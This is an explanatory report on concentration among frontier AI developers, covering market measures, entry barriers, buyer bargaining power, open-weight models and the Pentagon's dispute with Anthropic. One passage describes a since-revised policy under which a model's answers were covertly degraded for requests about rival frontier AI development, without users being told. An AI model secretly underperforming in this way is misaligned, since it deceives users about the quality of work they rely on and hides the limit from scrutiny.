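# Concentration among frontier AI developers and the diversity of voices in AI policy

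## Who builds frontier AI, and why they are few

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are few of them. In the United States, the usual list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, come closest.

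With so few frontier developers, people worry that one or two might pull so far ahead that everyone else depends on them. They also worry that several might remain rivals but agree on how fast to go and what to release, or that a few governments might agree on their behalf. In either case, officials who write AI policy might hear a narrower range of views, and the businesses, hospitals and ministries that buy AI might have no alternative but to accept whatever price and terms the seller sets. The counterargument is that developers racing each other cut corners on safety, so some coordination among them may be worthwhile despite these risks.

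Market power is a seller's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The only pharmacy on an island has far more of it than a bakery on a street full of bakeries. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. It can happen without bribery, for example when an agency learns everything it knows about a technology from the firms it oversees. Diversity of voices means how many kinds of people take part in making policy, how far their positions differ, and how much weight each carries. A hearing with twelve witnesses has little diversity if all twelve want the same thing or the committee listens to only one.

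Market power and political influence need not go together. A legislature could hear a wider range of views from four large rivals that lobby against each other than from forty small firms that speak through one trade association. Counting the sellers is therefore only a first step in assessing either one.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few sellers account for most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which they calculate by squaring each firm's market share in per cent and adding up the squares.

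HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives larger firms disproportionate weight in the index. In a hypothetical market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest firms merge, it rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase always equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The index reaches its maximum of 100², or 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 for the original four.

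The HHI can show that a few firms dominate a market, but not whether they have agreed on prices or on how much to sell. If the four firms made such an agreement while staying separate, their shares would not change, so the index would stay at 3,000. But as long as the agreement held, buyers would in effect face a single seller, and an index of 10,000 would describe their position better.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that US competition agencies adopted in 2023, sets the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800. Five equal firms exceed it, at 2,000, but six do not, at 1,667. If a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the agencies presume that the merger harms competition unless the companies show otherwise. The invented merger above would easily trigger this presumption. The agencies used the same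 threshold from 1982 until 2010, then raised it, and returned to 1,800 in 2023. Critics find it very low, but the law firm Vedder reports that the current administration has kept it. The threshold applies to mergers, and a company breaks no law by operating in a market above it.

### Why there are so few

The most obvious reason so few companies build frontier AI is that a developer must pay for research and training before its first sale, and that cost is the same however many people use the model. If it came to $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers would need $100 from each to recover it, and a company with one million would need $10,000. Real sums are larger. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).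 Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to about $800 billion of computing, by the commentator Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), based on the prospectus the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

Frontier AI resembles software in that the cost of serving an extra user is low next to the fixed cost of development. But an extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model takes up time on an expensive chip. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. The advantage of size is therefore a little weaker than in software, but still considerable. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on language model pricing, found that developers pass on training costs at well under one for one, with an elasticity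 of 0.43, because they spread them over more users. A small newcomer has fewer users to spread those costs over.

Developers also need specialised processors to train and run these models, and those without them cannot quickly buy enough of them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company responded by publishing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that others could run it on their own machines.

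Epoch AI estimates that the five largest "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres on a very large scale) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

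The cloud companies that rent computing capacity to frontier AI developers also invest in them and compete with them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic, while all three sell AI models of their own. Google also supplies Anthropic with chips, and profits if Anthropic does well, even though Google DeepMind competes with it. SpaceX has recently begun renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with SpaceXAI. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, US Federal Trade Commission staff described deals that gave the cloud companies equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The deals also committed developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. A supplier with rights like these may see a rival's plans early and can make it difficult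 for the rival to switch suppliers.

But the same deals are a large part of why OpenAI and Anthropic are as large as they are. Without them, companies that already owned data centres, above all Google, might have dominated frontier AI. The partnerships tie the developers to a few suppliers, but they have also added at least two sellers to the market. Anyone who wants to unwind them has to consider both effects.

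Talent is harder to quantify. Newcomers lack people who have built frontier models before, and the unpublished methods those people know. Some indirect evidence suggests that the methods matter a great deal. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its peers do. Labs generally keep such details secret for competitive reasons. AI also does a growing share of the research now, which could turn a lead in models into a lead in methods. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as resting the whole business plan on this loop, in which models help build better models, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

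The last cause is data from users. A company with millions of customers can see where its model fails and use what it learns to train the next one. A company that gives its weights away sees much less, since the model runs on other people's computers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) suggests that closed labs could pull away from open ones by training directly on user feedback. This is a forecast, and it has the weakest evidence of the causes listed here. If it is right, a larger market share would begin to lead to better models as well as result from them.

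### How concentrated is the market?

Measures of concentration among frontier AI developers differ by a factor of ten, depending on what they count. Most of the figures come from three sources. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on model access through an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends requests to a model. OpenAI receives 31 per cent and Google 9. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so its figure for Anthropic should be treated with some caution. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calculates shares for language-model services more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) provides an index for several layers of the industry, including traffic on OpenRouter, a platform through which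 software developers can reach hundreds of models.

| What is counted | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on API access, 2026 | about 4,070 | calculated from the shares in Menlo Ventures |
| Language-model services, early 2026 | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, 2026 | about 1,150 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Organisations that produce frontier models, 2025 | about 490 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
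| Cloud computing | 1,410 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Frontier models by country of the developer, 2026 | about 5,540 | *Artificial Intelligence* |

The lowest figure, 490, describes who makes models, whether or not anyone pays for them. The OpenRouter figure covers people who have chosen a service built for switching between suppliers, so it probably makes the market look more competitive than it is. Spending is the measure closest to what a competition lawyer would use, and it gives the highest figure of any that compares companies, equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized sellers. The country figure measures the concentration of capability in the United States and China, which matters more for politics between states than for a buyer's choice of supplier.

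The gap between use and spending is widest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Menlo Ventures puts their share at 19 per cent of business use but 4 per cent of spending. If both percentages refer to the same market, open models bring in roughly a sixth as much money per unit of use as closed models. The market therefore looks considerably more open when measured by use than by revenue.

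The sources also differ on whether concentration is rising or falling. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* the index falls by more than half, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI's share drops from 65 per cent to 34 and DeepSeek's rises from nothing to 13 per cent in eighteen months. The paper calls the result "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines, where the upper limit was 2,500, but 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the present ones. Menlo's shares show the opposite trend. A year earlier the same three companies had 40, 27 and 21 per cent, which gives an index of about 2,800, so on this measure concentration has risen by more than 1,200 points in twelve months. Both trends could be real, because the paper's shares stop in early 2026, before much of this year's surge in business spending, and include Chinese services that Menlo's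 business customers may hardly pay for. OpenAI lost its near-monopoly in the first years of the chatbot boom, but since then the market seems to be settling on two firms, at least among the buyers with the biggest budgets.

Market-wide averages also hide differences between uses. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own language model, breaks down OpenRouter traffic by task and finds that a few commercial providers dominate translation, programming, and legal and health work. Programming brings in the most revenue. By Menlo Ventures' figures, businesses spent $77.3 billion on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools.

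*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration by counting business relationships. Starting from 36 model providers and following their ties to other companies, it finds 1,204 organisations in the model layer, which is as concentrated as if it had fewer than 36 organisations of equal size. The method can show which companies depend on which others, but it counts a relationship worth a billion dollars the same as one worth a thousand. According to the paper, weighting by revenue would probably make concentration higher.

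Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five American labs were using at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about a million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. By ownership rather than use, all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent of the world total, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but their share may become much larger within a few years.

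### Could newcomers break in?

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, are among the sceptics who think these worries are overdone. They think AI markets remain contestable, meaning that even a dominant seller has to behave competitively because a newcomer could otherwise enter and take its customers. Regulators can learn little about such a market from a high HHI. They need to know whether newcomers can enter and whether customers will switch to them.

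Several 2026 figures support scepticism about how entrenched the leading AI developers are. Google has as much money, as many chips and as much data as any company, but its share of business API spending fell from 21 per cent to 9 per cent in a year. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, the economist Kharazian (2026) tracks payments by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and expenses company. In October, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI was at 6.3 per cent, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21 per cent over the same month.

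Those adoption figures support the sceptics in another way. Only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages add up to 85.4. At least 28.6 per cent of all businesses must therefore have been paying both, which is about half of those that buy AI. A customer with accounts at two suppliers can quickly shift work from one to the other. Contracts don't seem to hold customers in either. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed, multi-billion-dollar cloud commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep its customers happy.

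The sceptics' best evidence, though, comes from open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares open and closed models on a common scale of test scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

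A three-month lead is short, and it varies. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows daily until the next open release. When the model first appeared in October, without its weights, Artificial Analysis's main index put it ahead of every model except Claude Opus 5.5, at half that model's price, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two and a half weeks after that first appearance. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can finish.

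The true gap may be longer. Raschka measures from the date a closed model goes on sale, and labs may have reached the same score in private well before then. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from around the spring of 2026, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. A likely explanation is that developers of open models train, on purpose or by accident, on material close to the public questions. The analysis came before the latest Kimi models, so its numbers are probably out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of test is a reason to be cautious about any figure based on public ones.

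A lag of a few months matters more to some buyers than to others. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that would take a person under eight hours. Closed models lead on longer tasks, and spending has shifted to that work. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the price of each task collapses once they master it, and by then the closed labs are selling something more valuable. That would explain how open models can be only three months behind and have a fifth of the use, but a twenty-fifth of the revenue.

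The other new evidence concerns the cost of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan added that outside estimates had generally been too high. On its face this is good news for entrants, because more companies can afford to train a frontier model if it takes less computing than outsiders thought.

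The disclosure is weaker support than it looks. "Most" allows exceptions, and the largest Claude models may well have used more, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The final training run is also only part of the computing a developer needs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and a newcomer has to run experiments too, or already know their results. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. And if Anthropic uses less because its methods are better, the barrier to entry is different but no lower, because an entrant needs fewer chips for the final run but more of the know-how that the labs keep to themselves.

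The claim that frontier AI is contestable can be tested against the companies that have entered, and there have been more of them than economies of scale alone would predict. But the American entrants started with the resources of very large companies. SpaceXAI had the backing of SpaceX and what Kharazian calls an "immense compute advantage", and Amazon was already one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world. The Chinese entrants, DeepSeek and Moonshot, built strong models with far less hardware, but they have mostly remained a few months behind the frontier, and Moonshot ran short of machines to serve its customers.

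The pattern is close to an old forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It suggested that rising training costs could leave the frontier to an oligopoly while capabilities spread quickly behind it, with the cost of training a model of any given ability falling about a thousandfold in five years. The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics on models a few months behind the frontier, where competition is fierce and prices are falling fast. Their case is weaker at the frontier itself, where two companies take 86 per cent of business API spending and the leading companies change more readily than their number does.

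Their case also depends on companies continuing to act as they do now. Moonshot publishes its weights because that suits a firm short of chips, and it might stop if it had plenty. Governments could also ban open weights. Mozilla records that Washington debated doing so in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. And a market stays contestable only while its companies compete for each other's customers. If the leaders agreed to hold back, open models could still catch up with them, but only as long as their makers stayed outside the agreement and could get the chips.

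## How few sellers weaken buyers' bargaining power

How well a buyer does in a negotiation depends largely on what it would get if talks failed, which economists call its outside option. For a company that wants to use an AI model, the outside option is usually the next-best supplier, but it can also be running an open-weight model on its own machines or doing the work without AI.

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 20 to serve, so a deal creates a surplus of 80. The next-best supplier offers a weaker model worth 70 at a price of 10, which would leave the buyer with 60. The buyer won't accept less than that from the first seller, so only the remaining 20 is open to negotiation. If they split it equally, the buyer gets 70, the seller gets 10, and the price is 30. Without the other supplier, the whole 80 is open to negotiation. An equal split then gives each side 40,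 and the price doubles to 60, although the model is no better and costs no more to run.

If v is the model's value to the buyer, c the cost of serving it and d the buyer's outside option, then

price = (v + c − d) ÷ 2

For each unit of value that a buyer's outside option loses, the price rises by half a unit. The equal split is a simplification, and most customers pay a listed price without negotiating. But a seller that sets a listed price also has to consider how many customers would leave if it charged more, which depends on their alternatives.

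The number of sellers matters only through its effect on d. Two sellers may be enough to give buyers bargaining power if the second is nearly as good as the first and wants the business, but even five may not be if they have agreed to hold back. Subscribers alleged roughly that kind of agreement when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026.

Sellers have outside options too. A developer that is short of chips can sell the same computing time to someone else, so it loses little when one customer leaves. If another customer would bring the seller a profit of 10, only 10 of the original 80 is left to negotiate over, and the price rises from 30 to 35.

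### The cost of leaving

Switching costs are the money, time and risk that a buyer takes on by changing supplier. In the example, if moving to the next-best supplier would cost the buyer 30, its outside option is worth 30 instead of 60, and the price rises to 45 even though the buyer stays with its current supplier.

A business that changes models has to rewrite its prompts, retest its product and retrain staff. In banking or health care, the paperwork may be harder than the technical work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses dislike adding another supplier that holds their data because they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. A customer that wants to leave Anthropic for a rival may face the same work, so rules meant to protect data can also help existing suppliers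 keep their customers.

Many businesses reduce this problem by paying both Anthropic and OpenAI, as the Ramp data showed, though they then need a second contract and a second round of testing. Their ability to switch may also help customers who have only one supplier, because a developer with a single price list can't easily charge loyal customers more than those about to leave. Having a second supplier helps much less if both suppliers insist on the same condition, or if only one of their models can do the job.

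### Terms other than price

The same reasoning applies to contract terms other than price. At a price of 30, the buyer in the example has a surplus of 70. If the seller adds a condition that costs the buyer 15, the surplus falls to 55 and the buyer leaves, because it can get 60 elsewhere. A buyer with no alternative pays 60 and has a surplus of 40. It accepts the same condition, because it still has a surplus of 25 and would have none without the deal.

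In theory, two parties who could bargain over every clause would keep a condition only if the seller gained more from it than the buyer lost, and would adjust the price to compensate the buyer. Large banks may come close to bargaining this way. Most customers accept standard terms and can respond to a bad clause only by going elsewhere.

Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to roughly a year's fees. Under such a limit, a hypothetical clinic that pays $50,000 a year for a model would have to bear $1.95 million of a $2 million loss caused by the model's errors. The clinic could ask for a higher limit if several suppliers were competing for its business, but if there were only one, it would have to buy insurance, accept the risk or do without the model.

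Sellers can also limit how much customers use a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to require subscribers to buy usage credits from 23 June unless it had enough capacity to extend the initial period, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A shortage of chips explains this limit better than a lack of competition does, but customers can avoid the shortage only if another supplier has spare capacity.

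Customers can also lose access to a model. In June the US government moved to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone in response, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) reported. Customers who had built on Fable 5, one of the two models, had to use something else until Anthropic restored access. A business that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, since nobody can switch off its copy remotely.

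The clearest test of buyers' power in 2026 was a dispute over whether Anthropic could keep business customers' data. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their prompts or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep both for 30 days. The new rule overrode those agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's reason was that people who misuse a model for serious crime can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, or use stolen credentials, and that it can't see the pattern if it deletes each exchange immediately.

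Customers objected, and they could switch to other suppliers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* notes that OpenAI and other rivals still offered to keep no records. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". In September Anthropic announced a new system in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Software checks them for misuse, and the customer's staff, not Anthropic's, review anything suspicious. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention.

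The bargaining example predicts this outcome when buyers have a good outside option. The compromise also kept the monitoring, so Anthropic didn't have to give up the purpose of the original rule. But the customers who helped design it were unusually powerful. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Thirty-day retention was still the default in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A small firm may benefit from what the banks negotiated, but only if it is eligible.

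### Buying from a competitor

Some buyers depend on a supplier that also competes with them. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that this gives developers a reason to treat some customers badly. Most start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they build applications on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell their own applications. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to companies that make coding tools and competes with them through Claude Code.

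A developer in this position could charge a rival more, slow down its service or cut it off. It could also track the rival's use of the model to find out which features are popular, and then copy them. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, compares the power to cut off a customer to a "kill switch" and adds that slowing the service would be harder to detect.

The main example in both works is Anthropic's decision in mid-2025 to end Windsurf's access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy the coding company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. This shows that a developer can and will cut off a customer, but it is weaker evidence that developers favour their own applications. Anthropic seems to have acted because of who might buy Windsurf, and it kept supplying other coding companies.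 Windsurf could also turn to other models, though that helps less when users want Claude in particular. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid unjust discrimination of this kind.

Developers also restrict what customers may build. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 the company began to enforce part of this ban through the model itself, which led to a sharp argument about whether safety measures can be a pretext for limiting competition.

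The policy appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *10th June 2026*. When software detected a request for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or systems for training a model on many machines, it would make Fable's answers less useful. Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and it would not tell users. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

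Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. It also wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. The company said it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Ball said it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead.

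Anthropic apologised and reversed part of the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see when this happened. In a statement quoted in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can test a visible one for weaknesses, so a hidden one could be narrower, raise fewer false alarms and be ready sooner. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction on frontier development.

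The secrecy was the worst part for buyers. A customer who gets a refusal can try another supplier, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame the prompt, or conclude that the task is too hard for any model, and never look elsewhere.

The remaining restriction is harder to judge. If helping rivals to build dangerous systems is a real risk, a developer has a good reason to refuse, even if refusing also protects its business. In its document, Anthropic found the model well below its own engineers in research ability, which doesn't make the risk look urgent, and it called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading. But a motive to limit competition doesn't prove that the safety concern was insincere, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each consideration mattered.

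### Models for chosen customers

For some models, the developer decides who may buy at all before any negotiation over terms. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Instead, the company formed Project Glasswing, a coalition of more than 40 organisations that maintain important software and infrastructure. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Members could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

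In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Singh warned that the coalition could become a front for an illegal cartel. Google and CrowdStrike could use Mythos, while smaller browser makers could not use it to secure their browsers and smaller security companies had to wait. Members would also share technical information, which could make it easier for them to coordinate in other ways. Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members, and noted that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing.

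Singh also suspects that AI companies exaggerate the dangers. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release. GPT-2 is a weak comparison for Mythos, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Releasing Mythos to everyone at once would have given attackers the same tool as defenders. But the concern about a head start holds even if the danger is entirely real, because a company outside the coalition is at a disadvantage against a competitor inside it.

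Access has widened since then. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but blocks risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. By September general customers could use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write attacks that exploit them. Professionals who needed more access could apply for it through verification programmes, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The company was working with the US government to add more organisations, including some abroad.

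An application process is fairer than a list of invited partners because overlooked companies can at least apply, but it still leaves buyers in a weak position. A foreign hospital or a small security firm can't get access by offering to pay more, and its only alternative is to buy a less capable model. Customers who depend on the developer's approval may also hesitate to criticise it or negotiate other terms, although there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

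### Prices and open models in 2026

Prices for a given level of capability have fallen, whereas they would probably have stayed high if a few sellers were exploiting weak buyers. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge, and $50 per million output tokens. In September Anthropic cut the price of rereading text that the model had already processed by 75 per cent, which made a typical workload about 25 per cent cheaper. In November it cut its main prices by a fifth, to $8 and $40, and the price of rereading by the same proportion. A typical workload that cost $100 in June would therefore cost about $60 in November, assuming the new model used the same number of tokens. The newer models are also more capable. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, at a lower effort setting, could match the results of Fable 5 at a much lower cost.

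Constellation Research attributes the September cut to pressure from open models and from Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta. That pressure probably explains part of the cut, but prices can fall without buyers becoming more powerful. If the cost of serving the model in the example fell from 20 to 10 and nothing else changed, the price would fall from 30 to 25 and the seller's profit would rise from 10 to 15, so the seller would keep half of the saving. An outsider would need to know the developer's costs as well as its prices to tell who is gaining.

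The spread of Chinese open-weight models is more direct evidence that buyers have alternatives. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report led by their Republican chairs. The committees found that these models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committees also concluded that no American open-weight model can compete with them at the same price and performance. Amazon's Ergo comes fairly close to them on test scores, but the committees may be right about the price.

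The report examines Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in developers' revenue figures. Three companies can't show how common the practice is, and the committees present them only as illustrations.

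The chairs see this choice as a trap because they believe China is giving models away to make other countries dependent, and has already begun to charge for what comes next. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars. The chairs also warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems in the models.

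The comparison with Huawei works better for security than for bargaining. A hidden flaw in a model could be as harmful as one in a telephone network. But a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using that copy for free, whatever Alibaba charges later. The company becomes dependent on Alibaba only if it needs later versions and Alibaba stops publishing them. Even then, it could move to another supplier at the usual switching cost.

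According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whatever its merits for security, such a ban would make closed models more expensive for the buyers it covered. If the next-best supplier in the bargaining example were a Chinese open model with no replacement, the ban would raise the price from 30 to 60. The effect would be smaller for long and difficult tasks, where open models are already a poor substitute.

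### The Defense Department against Anthropic

Neither Anthropic nor the US Defense Department, which has far more power than most buyers, would give way in their dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

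Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws a timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company's products a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days. Even the Pentagon allowed itself up to half a year to replace one supplier, which illustrates the switching costs buyers face.

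Both sides could walk away, because the department could buy models from other developers and $200 million was a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. But the department, unlike any private customer, could also declare Anthropic a risk and stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so that Anthropic lost business with other buyers as well. The department's authority as a government affected the outcome as much as its size as a customer did.

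The case also suggests that the public does not always gain when buyers become stronger, because a stronger buyer gets terms closer to what it wants, whether or not they are good for anyone else. Many people would regard limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as a protection, and here a powerful buyer was trying to remove them. But critics of Anthropic can reasonably ask why a private company should decide which lawful uses are open to an elected government.

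Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in the department's favour on the second law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Customers of any closed model face this risk, because the developer can change the product after they have bought it.

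The ruling allows the department to continue removing Claude and to bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, an analysis published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

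## How AI companies influence policy

A company that dislikes a government decision can comply, try to change the law, or go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. It can also try to shape a law before it passes. AI companies have had many opportunities to do that because legislators are still writing most of the rules specific to AI.

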